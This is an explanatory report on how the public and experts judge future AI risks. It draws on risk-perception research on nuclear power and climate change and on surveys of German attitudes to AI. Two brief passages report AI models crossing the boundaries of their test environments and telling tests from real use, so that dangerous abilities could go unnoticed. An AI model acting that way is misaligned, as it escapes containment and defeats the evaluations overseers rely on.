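# How the public and policymakers judge future AI risks they have not experienced

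## Judging a danger by feeling and by calculation

Risk perception is the study of how people judge dangers, including why some seem more serious than others, and how those judgements affect what people do, buy and vote for. Psychologists developed much of the field from the 1970s onward, with studies of nuclear power, floods, smoking, chemicals and gambling. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same questions, but the most serious harms that researchers associate with it lie in the future, so voters and lawmakers have to judge them in advance.

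Public debate keeps returning to four of these harms. The first is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The second is that people could use AI to make weapons, above all biological and chemical ones, that they could not make unaided. The third is mass job loss, if machines take over a wide range of office and knowledge work faster than new jobs appear. The fourth is human extinction, which people usually discuss as a possible result of losing control or of a weapon. Researchers call a risk existential when it threatens extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

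Nobody has experienced any of these dangers at full scale, though some people have experienced smaller, related ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference survey by a mostly Chinese group of researchers and companies with foreign contributors, cites a Bank of Korea study of jobs. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Later that year, the World Internet Conference cited advanced models that had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. On weapons, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 in response to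 test results rather than an attack, because the tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

Ordinary AI harm is common. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 incidents and hazards reported in the press in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. They include fraud with faked voices and videos, impersonation, and disputed automated decisions. A person can therefore have seen AI go wrong many times without experiencing the kind of harm this report is about.

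### Probability times size

One way to judge a danger is to estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be, and to give reasons for both estimates that other people can check. That is analytic assessment. In its simplest form it multiplies the two numbers. Where a choice has several possible outcomes, the analyst multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

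Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. Now suppose a newspaper reports that one man died after following a chatbot's advice. That death has already happened, so the loss is one death. By this calculation the first loss is 80 million times as large as the second, but many readers would feel the second more.

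The 80 million is an average of the example's two possible outcomes, nobody dying and everybody dying, rather than a forecast. It is useful for comparing options. A measure that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would save 40 million expected lives, which policymakers can weigh against its cost and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. Someone may object that counting the living leaves out the generations who would never be born, or that lives do not add up like sums of money. Either objection changes L, the size of the loss, but leaves open the value of p, its probability, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about AI.

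### Feelings, images and examples

People rarely judge everyday dangers by calculation. In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) describe a faster way that relies on affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad. Affect is a "faint whisper of emotion" that a person may not notice, and they suggest trying it with the words "treasure" and "hate". They argue that experience has attached some positive or negative feeling to every image in a person's mind, and that people asked about a hazard consult these feelings because doing so is easier than weighing reasons. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic when the overall feeling replaces separate estimates of risk and benefit. The idea grew out of studies in which people rated nuclear power and other hazards.

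*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) puts more weight on conflict between feeling and calculation. It claims that people both evaluate a risk and feel worry, fear or dread about it, and that they often follow the feeling when the two disagree. The two can disagree because fear responds to things that a calculation ignores. One is how vivid the outcome is. In a study the paper cites, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all possible causes, although the second policy also covers terrorism. Another is how near the threat is in time. Fear tends to rise as a threat approaches, even when its odds stay the same. Time is one part of what psychologists call psychological distance.

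People who judge a danger by fear also misjudge both its probability and its size, in different ways. On size, Slovic and colleagues report that people respond strongly to the difference between no deaths and one, but weakly to the difference between 500 and 600, a pattern called psychophysical numbing. They quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who was moved by seeing one man suffer but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". In one experiment, some people were told that new airport equipment might save 150 lives in a crash, and others that it might save 98% of those 150. The second group supported the equipment more, even though it would save fewer lives. People readily see that saving 98% of anything is good, but most have no feeling for 150 lives as a quantity.

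When people fear an outcome, their reactions seem to depend little on its probability, as long as it is possible. In an experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome at different odds. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, not far from the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%. In laboratory studies of people waiting for a shock, heart rate rose with the expected strength of the shock, but the stated chance of getting it made no difference unless that chance was zero.

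For the hypothetical 1% chance of 8 billion deaths, the two findings predict opposite errors. Numbing would make 8 billion deaths feel like far fewer, while a vivid image of extinction would make a 1% chance feel much larger than it is. Which effect is stronger must depend on whether a person pictures extinction or thinks of it abstractly, and we cannot learn that from an experiment with a brief shock. The psychology is therefore a good reason to distrust the strength of a feeling about AI, but not by itself a reason to think the feeling is too strong or too weak.

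People also use a shortcut based on memory, judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed this in ten studies in *Availability*. In one, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. For most of the letters, 105 people chose the first position, and the typical estimate was that it was twice as common. All five letters are in fact more common in third place, but words that begin with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

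Nobody can look up the chance of a particular divorce, recession or war the way they can look up the answer in that experiment. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a story comes easily, and impossible if no plausible one comes. They thought that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war would raise the viewer's estimate of the chance of one, and that a single compelling story makes other stories harder to think of. They based this part of the paper on common observation and other people's work, not on an experiment of their own, but it is the part that bears on AI. By this account, someone who can picture one route to an AI catastrophe may rate it as probable, and may also find it harder to think of other routes or of ways that one could fail. Someone who can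 picture no route may dismiss the risk, but failing to imagine a route would be no better evidence than imagining one.

### Familiar dangers and new ones

Feeling and calculation can both be sound ways to judge a danger. People knew which animals to avoid long before anyone had a theory of probability. Slovic and colleagues adopted the distinction between two modes of thought from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who had called the slower one "rational", but they renamed it "analytic" because they saw much rationality in both. In their view, the two modes always work together, and reasoning goes badly without feeling to guide it.

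The best-known evidence for this is a card game that the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues devised. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the richer decks also held occasional losses so heavy that anyone who stayed with them lost money. Players with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the bad decks sooner than healthy players did and often went bankrupt. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, while the patients did not. Loewenstein and colleagues accept the result but point out that the designers had built a game in which fear helps players win. Someone could just as easily build a game in which the frightening deck is the better one, and the patients would then come out ahead. Loewenstein's group thinks real life contains such games too, and gives the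 example of employees who kept their pensions in safe bonds and missed the much higher long-term return on shares.

Feeling is a better guide to danger when it is informed by experience. The same is true of availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Frequent events are usually easier to recall, so a person who guesses the local divorce rate from the marriages of acquaintances will often be close. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Ganzach in which financial analysts associated higher returns with higher risk when they judged familiar stocks. They judged unfamiliar stocks by a general liking or disliking, and thought the ones they liked were both safer and more profitable. The danger of smoking is well known to the public, but each new smoker has no experience of it. In one survey, more than 85% of adult smokers and about 80% of those aged 14 to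 22 said they would not start if they had the choice again. They had heard of addiction when they began, but did not know what it was like.

When nobody has experienced a danger, people's feelings about it have to come from something else, such as a resemblance, a story or other people's reactions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that monkeys raised in cages show no fear of snakes until they see a wild-raised monkey take fright, and then they acquire the fear almost at once. They don't learn to fear flowers from a film edited to make a monkey seem afraid of one. Evolution appears to have prepared some fears and not others, and people too are often calm about cars and guns but tense about a spider in a cage. Loewenstein and colleagues find it "tempting" to explain in this way why public concern about hazards such as global warming and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, lags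 behind the evidence. They also describe alarms that experts thought groundless, such as the one over traces of cyanide in Chilean grapes, so people can fear an unfamiliar danger too much as well as too little.

### Calculating without a record

Calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe is also difficult, because there are no past cases to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable and can only be estimated by a knowledgeable and consistent person. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence on AI risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The laboratory studies have become less reliable because models are now better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The World Internet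 Conference also finds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are insufficiently understood.

The expected loss in the invented example therefore depends heavily on the 1% probability, the figure with the least evidence behind it. A probability of 0.001% would give an expected loss of 80,000 deaths, and 10% would give 800 million. Two careful people could hold these two estimates, which differ by a factor of ten thousand, and no record of past cases could settle their disagreement.

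Feeling also affects experts' estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The odds are identical, but "20 out of every 100" brought to mind a man attacking someone. People also make errors when they calculate quickly, particularly when quantities multiply. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. The median guess was 512 when the numbers were listed in ascending order and 2,250 when they were listed in descending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

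Analysis still has one advantage, because it can break a claim into steps and test some of them. For example, researchers can test whether an AI system can find weaknesses in software. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the weaknesses in real programs. Such a result supports one step in an argument about cyberattacks or loss of control, but not the other steps. This kind of evidence also arrives slowly, while the systems change fast. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave their societies exposed to the harm.

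## Nuclear power: why lay and expert ratings of risk differ, and where AI falls

In the 1970s, people judging the risk of nuclear power faced much the same problem as people judging AI now. No reactor accident had killed large numbers of people, so engineers estimated the chance of one from the ways a reactor's parts might fail. According to *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, the odds against an accident of that size were put at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year. Multiplying the deaths by the yearly chance gives an expected loss of fewer than two deaths in a thousand years, not counting smaller accidents or later cancers. Many Americans still considered nuclear power one of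 the most dangerous technologies, and the three psychologists wanted to know why.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

The engineer Chauncey Starr had already tried, in 1969, to infer from behaviour how much risk people accept. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a later review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of its activities by trial and error, and he looked for that balance in accident and economic data. He concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things they don't, such as food preservatives.

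The psychologists doubted Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. For their first study, in 1978, they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members thought most of the risks were too high, and their ratings of existing risk were barely related to their ratings of benefit. These findings undermined Starr's assumption that society had already struck the right balance between the two. But the members were willing to accept more risk from activities they found more useful, which supported one part of his theory.

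*Rating the Risks* compared 15 experts in risk assessment with three lay groups: League members and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. Each person ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky 10 points and scored the rest relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

The lay groups agreed that motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were very risky, and that vaccinations, home appliances and power mowers were fairly safe. They disagreed about nuclear power, which the League members and the students ranked first and the Active Club ranked eighth. The experts ranked it 20th, below swimming (Los Angeles Times, 1994), but they saw more risk in surgery, X-rays and electric power than the lay groups did.

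Lay people had a rough idea of how many people each hazard kills, but they also considered something else when they rated its risk. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that "risk" seemed to mean little else to them. Lay ratings followed them only moderately, even though lay people's own estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the technical ones.

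The researchers also asked how many times more people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% implied 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the expectation of such disasters explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's rated risk and its usual death toll. It cannot explain the ratings in general, because few other hazards can cause a disaster on that scale.

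### Dread and the unknown

The groups then rated each hazard on nine characteristics: whether people face it voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well those exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how much a person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents saw them as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to cause a catastrophe.

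Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. Hazards that people thought voluntary, for instance, also tended to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying dimensions that would account for such a pattern. The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and fitted, in effect, a model with two dimensions:

rating of hazard i on characteristic j ≈ aⱼ₁ × Dᵢ + aⱼ₂ × Uᵢ

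D and U are the hazard's scores on the two dimensions, and the two a's show how strongly the characteristic depends on each. The analyst picks the values that best reproduce the correlations, then rotates the axes so that each characteristic depends mostly on one of them. The psychologists named the dimensions themselves, calling one dread risk because it grouped dread with catastrophe, death and lack of control, and the other unknown risk because it grouped being new with being unobservable, delayed and poorly understood.

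Ratings by experts and lay people produced much the same two dimensions, as did later studies with more hazards. Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, the 1987 article in *Science* that made the approach famous, maps 81 hazards using ratings on 18 characteristics. Some studies found a third dimension, the number of people exposed. The structure of the ratings hardly changed when researchers divided nuclear power into separate hazards such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents.

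Dread mattered most to the lay groups. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter they wanted the regulation to be. The League members' and students' ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own death estimates for normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk ratings almost perfectly. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because saying you dread a hazard is close to calling it risky. The experts rated the nine characteristics much as everyone else did, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of them. They knew that nuclear power was new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but they did not count this as risk. Whether lay people are wrong to count it is a dispute about values as well as facts.

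### Why Three Mile Island cost so much

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later cancers. Yet governments tightened regulation, reactors around the world ran less, and new ones became more expensive to build. These effects cost far more than the repairs, the cleanup and the other direct damage. The Los Angeles Times reports that by 1980, 63% of the public opposed nuclear power and 28% were willing to accept it, although opinion had been turning against it throughout the 1970s, so the accident cannot account for all of the opposition.

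Analysts at the time often modelled the social cost of an accident that kills N people as Nᵃ, where the exponent a is greater than 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. The model fails here because it assigns zero social cost to an accident that kills no one, whatever the exponent, even if the accident causes a crisis in the industry.

Slovic and colleagues proposed that an accident also matters for what people learn from it about future trouble, which they called its signal value. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model alerts them to a possible fault in every car of that model. The public learned from Three Mile Island that a potentially catastrophic technology might not be under control.

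They tested the idea in two small studies. In the first, 21 women rated ten invented accidents. Their ratings of the suffering an accident caused depended closely on how many people it killed. Their ratings of how much it would worry them, how widely the media should report it and how much money should go into preventing another were unrelated to the number of deaths and depended instead on how informative the accident was. In the second study, 78 students considered 30 hazards and judged how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. These judgments correlated 0.58 with the hazard's score on dread, 0.71 with its score on unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. They also correlated 0.94 with ratings of how serious the accident would be, but the same students gave both sets of ratings, which may have raised that correlation. The accidents in both studies were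 hypothetical.

A strong reaction to a signal can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers expect a country to have one serious reactor accident every 1,000 years. A person is 90% sure the engineers are right, but allows a 10% chance that the true rate is one every 20 years. That person should put the chance of an accident next year at 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. If an accident then happens, the person should become about 85% sure that the engineers are wrong, because an accident is fifty times as likely if they are. The estimated chance for the following year rises to about 4%, roughly seven times the earlier figure, even if the accident killed no one. A bus crash has no such effect, because thousands of earlier crashes have already shown how often buses crash.

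This makes signals most important where the probability comes from argument rather than a long record, as it does with AI. The public may have misread Three Mile Island, or changed its estimate by the wrong amount. But Slovic and colleagues were surely right that a planner should take such signals into account, and they suggested that great expense might be justified to prevent small but frightening reactor accidents. The much worse accident at Chernobyl, seven years after Three Mile Island, allowed a more direct test. McDaniels (1988) compared a small survey of perceived nuclear risk with a larger one taken in late May 1986, about a month after the disaster, and found that attitudes had changed in predictable ways. He thought his might be the first study of how a single event changes perceptions of risk.

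### Risk, benefit and liking

Dread is a feeling, so people may be judging a hazard by how they feel about it, which is called the affect heuristic, instead of weighing its features. The main evidence for this comes from how people judge risk and benefit together. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported that the riskier people think an activity is, the less useful they think it is, and that this inverse relation is linked to how strongly they like or dislike the activity. If anything, one would expect the opposite, because a society tends to give up activities that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain should be the more useful ones.

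People who rate a technology's benefits as higher tend to rate its risks as lower, but this correlation alone cannot show whether feeling produces it. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this by telling people only that the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power were large or small, or only that its risk was high or low. People who read that the benefits were large tended to rate the risk as lower, though they had read nothing about risk. The other texts also shifted ratings of the risk or benefit they left out in the predicted direction. In another experiment, Finucane's group made people give their ratings in a hurry. The inverse relation became stronger, which fits the idea that people rely more on feeling when they have less time to reason.

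In 2022, Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment in two larger studies, using stricter analysis. They again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. If a single feeling drove both judgements, telling people that either the risk or the benefit was high or low should change the other judgement, so this result counts somewhat against the simplest version of the theory. A rival explanation is that people want their opinions to be consistent and adjust one to match the other. The time-pressure result doesn't rule this out, because matching two answers takes little time.

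Not everyone judges this way. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who looked at individuals instead of averages and found four patterns. One group, which they called polarized, saw useful activities as safe and dangerous ones as useless, as the affect heuristic predicts. Another group thought in terms of trade-offs and saw some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. A third group attended mainly to risk, and the fourth mainly to benefit.

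### What Germans expect of AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used rating scales of this kind to study AI. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI would do or be in ten years. For each statement, they rated whether it would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

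On average, people rated the statements as slightly likely (+12.7), fairly risky (+34.7), neither useful nor useless (−5.2) and somewhat negative overall (−19.7). These averages depend on which statements the researchers chose, and many described bad outcomes. Perceived likelihood had no significant correlation with risk, benefit or overall value. Risk and benefit were negatively correlated (−0.52). Overall value correlated −0.80 with risk and +0.90 with benefit. In a regression that included both, benefit had the larger coefficient (0.67, against −0.49 for risk), and together they explained about 96% of the differences in value between statements.

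Brauner and colleagues accept that their German survey captured quick, heuristic judgements, so it doesn't show that participants carefully weighed risk against benefit and gave benefit more weight. Half of the participants finished the whole questionnaire, including 75 ratings, within 9.8 minutes, so a typical participant spent less than eight seconds on each rating. If Finucane's group is right about time pressure, answering this quickly should also strengthen the inverse relation between risk and benefit that the survey measures. The wording of the items contributes too, because "AI is misused by criminals" describes a harm and "AI improves our health" a benefit. People would rate these in opposite directions on both scales, whether or not they relied on a feeling.

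Some of the ratings make little sense as probability times size of harm. People rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at +42, below that of AI independently writing the news, at +50. Perceived likelihood alone does not explain the lower rating for extinction, because people thought extinction somewhat unlikely but AI administering justice even less likely, and they rated the risk of the latter at +65. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine facing an automated judge than the end of the species, but the survey did not collect people's reasons.

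*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares the responses of 119 academics who work on AI with those of the German public to the same statements. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint. Each pair of figures gives the public's first.

| In ten years, AI … | Will happen | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
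| is misused by criminals | 67.7 / 90.5 | 68.4 / 77.8 | −66.1 / −92.1 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 / −24.2 | 57.2 / 43.9 | −45.8 / −50.8 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 / 56.5 | 48.7 / 46.4 | −33.5 / 2.9 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 / −76.0 | 42.3 / 30.7 | −43.4 / −80.8 |
| independently drives cars | 68.9 / 60.2 | 36.1 / −11.1 | 3.6 / 50.0 |

The experts expected more of the developments to happen, and on average saw less risk and more benefit in them. But they thought criminal misuse was both more likely and worse than the public did. They rated job losses about as risky as the public did, but slightly positive overall. Some of the biggest disagreements about likelihood were over loss of control and extinction, two of the most serious dangers, which the public thought were much more likely. Likelihood was rated on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", so a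 score such as −19.8 is not a probability. Many people who had no idea may have chosen a point near the middle.

Risk also counted for less in the experts' overall opinions. Among the public, the coefficient for benefit was about twice that for risk, and among the experts about three times. This resembles the nuclear studies, where experts left out much of what lay people meant by risk, but limits in the expert sample weaken the comparison. Only about 25 experts rated each statement. The researchers recruited experts largely through their own networks and by emailing authors in the field, and 11 of those recruited claimed no more than basic knowledge of AI. The experts were also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and mostly men. Since older people in the public sample saw more risk in AI, age may account for some of the gap. Brauner and colleagues describe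 the differences as small.

### AI on the map of hazards

These findings do not place AI on the dimensions of dread and unknown risk, because Brauner's group did not ask about control, novelty, voluntariness or the other characteristics that define them. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but bases this on theory and earlier work, not measurement. The description is plausible, since extinction would be catastrophic and fatal, most people would have no choice about it, and its causes would be new and hard to observe. On those traits, AI belongs with nuclear power, high on both dimensions.

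AI is much broader than nuclear power and may not have one position. The Germans rated the risk of AI being humorous at −22.5 and of AI as a conversation partner for old people at −5.9. If researchers asked only about "AI", each person would have to decide which of these things to rate. It would be better to have people rate the uses and dangers separately, as the nuclear researchers did with mining and waste transport.

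How people judge AI's risks may depend as much on what they think AI resembles as on how they score it on the rating scales. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Johnson and Tversky asked people to judge hazards by similarity. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its profile on the rating scales was very different. Johnson and Tversky suspected that people viewed nuclear power less favorably because it resembled nuclear war. They also noted that when someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other medicines but not of food, which would have been just as easy to poison. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks of AI as a kind of weapon would respond very differently to the same news than someone who thinks of it as office software.

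### Averages, individuals and behaviour

The dread and unknown dimensions describe differences between hazards much better than differences between people. Researchers in the early studies averaged everyone's ratings before comparing hazards. Slovic and colleagues later reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people to see whether those who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. The link was weak, with the correlation between dread and perceived risk reaching 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Six of the other characteristics had almost no relation to perceived risk. The most consistent link was with wanting the risk reduced, but that correlation averaged 0.43 between people, compared with 0.81 across hazards.

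Careless answers and different ways of using the scales would weaken such correlations even if the theory were right. Agreement would too, because if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people fear it more than others. Gardner and colleagues therefore sought out people who disagreed, including environmentalists, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among their 367 respondents, they found many of the same relationships that earlier studies had found across hazards.

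For AI, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit does appear when people are compared with one another. Members of the German public who saw more risk across the statements they rated also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was only −0.30 among the experts, who seem to have been readier to see AI as both dangerous and useful. National averages can also hide very different outlooks. Rafe and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults to group people by their pattern of answers to nine questions about AI risk. They classified 29.1% as Extreme Alarm, 42.8% as Concerned Pragmatists, 17.5% as Moderate Skeptics and 10.6% as ambivalent.

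People's risk ratings also may not match their behaviour. Someone who calls AI risky in a questionnaire may use it every day, and someone who wants strict regulation may never vote on the issue. Starr inferred what people wanted from what they had done, although this required doubtful assumptions. Research on AI relies heavily on what people say. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. It found almost no studies of public attitudes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, although many of the arguments about extinction concern AI of that kind.

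## Climate change: learning of a danger by description instead of experience

Many people feared nuclear power more than experts did, but in the early 2000s citizens and officials in many countries showed little concern about climate change while climate scientists were alarmed. Elke Weber, who studied decisions at Columbia University, argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that much of this difference came from how each group had learned of the danger. People can learn about a risk by living through its results, usually many times, or by reading or hearing someone else's summary of what might happen and how likely it is. Weber thought that experience is far better at producing worry, and that people rarely take precautions without worry. Most people in 2006 knew of global warming only from descriptions.

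Experience can also calm people, as Weber's example of a childhood vaccine shows. Some parents refuse the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough after reading that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember thousands of children who had no trouble. Weber concedes that doctors also consider public health, which parents may not. Still, people seem to worry more about a rare harm when they have only read about it than when they have seen many cases in which it didn't happen.

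### Reading the odds or drawing the outcomes

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and a colleague tested this idea on 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Each of six problems offered a choice between two options that won or lost points worth 2 cents each. Half of the students decided from description, reading every amount and its probability on a screen. The other half decided from experience, using two buttons that each showed one randomly drawn outcome of an option per press. They could press as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for money. Each student faced three of the problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each form.

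The table lists the option with the better average result first, then the share of each group that chose it.

| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after drawing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
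| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the problem most like a disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average (0.1 × 32), so it is slightly worse. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who drew outcomes. In all six problems, the students who read about the rarest outcome seemed to give it more weight than those who drew outcomes did. The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the problem with a 20% chance of winning 4 was small enough to be explained by chance.

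Many of the students who drew outcomes never saw the rare one. If an outcome has probability p, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws don't affect each other, so the chance of missing it in all n draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The typical student drew seven times from the button with a 10% chance of winning 32. The chance of missing the prize in all seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, but 18 of the 25 students (72%) never saw it. Half of the students drew seven times or fewer, and someone who stops after three draws misses the prize 73% of the time. With so few students, luck may also have played a part. Seven blanks in a row are weak evidence about the chance of a prize, because they would still turn up about one time in twenty if that chance were 35%.

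Drawing more often helps less than one might expect. Hertwig and colleagues calculate what would happen if 1,000 people each drew 20 times with the same 10% chance of a prize. The expected number of prizes is two, and 285 people would get exactly two, 323 would get more, and 392 would get one or none. More people would therefore underestimate the chance than overestimate it, although the average estimate would be correct.

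Later draws also mattered more than earlier ones. When the researchers split each student's draws in half, the later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half 59%. Weber concludes that, because people give extra weight to recent outcomes, they worry too little about a rare event most of the time, when it probably hasn't happened lately, and too much when it has just occurred. A few bad draws can make a large difference. In the choice involving a loss of 32, all 12 students who had drawn that loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 who had drawn it at least that often did so.

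Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the students might have weighed what they saw correctly. Someone who has drawn seven blanks has no reason to allow for a loss that never appeared, so the error would come from the sample, not the person's judgement. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people neglect rare events more than this explains. The largest body of evidence partly supports both views. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but it persisted when experiments nearly eliminated sampling error. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage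 points, smaller than in 2004. It reached about 20 points when one option was a sure thing and, by the same measure, almost vanished when both were risky.

If small samples are the main cause of people's misjudgement, then showing them a longer record should correct it. That would work for vaccines but not for a danger that has never happened, because there are no past cases to show.

### One lifetime of weather

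A warming climate changes the odds of events that people have lived through, but one person's experience barely reveals the change. In a hypothetical town with a 1% chance of a severe flood each year, someone who lives there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing one (0.99³⁰). If warming doubles the yearly chance to 2%, that person still has a 55% chance of never seeing one, so they will probably experience no severe flood whether or not the risk has doubled.

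Weber thought that even farmers and fishermen, who depend on the weather, might get too little feedback to become alarmed. Climate scientists had seen changes in the Arctic and on Pacific islands firsthand, and they had better data and more trust in models. A serious hurricane could alarm everyone else, but only if people connected it with global warming rather than bad luck. Weber expected the damage to convince the public eventually, though perhaps too late to prevent much of it.

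The button experiment fits this account only in part. The students who relied on description gave the rare loss more weight, so if the public knew climate change purely by description, the experiment would predict too much concern. Weber's argument also depends on the claims that people keep judging the climate by their own uneventful years even after hearing the scientists, and that a description causes worry only when it evokes a strong feeling. She points out that people sometimes ignore a small described risk altogether, for example by failing to buy subsidised flood insurance. Both claims are plausible, but a two-button game played for a few cents cannot establish either.

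### What people picture

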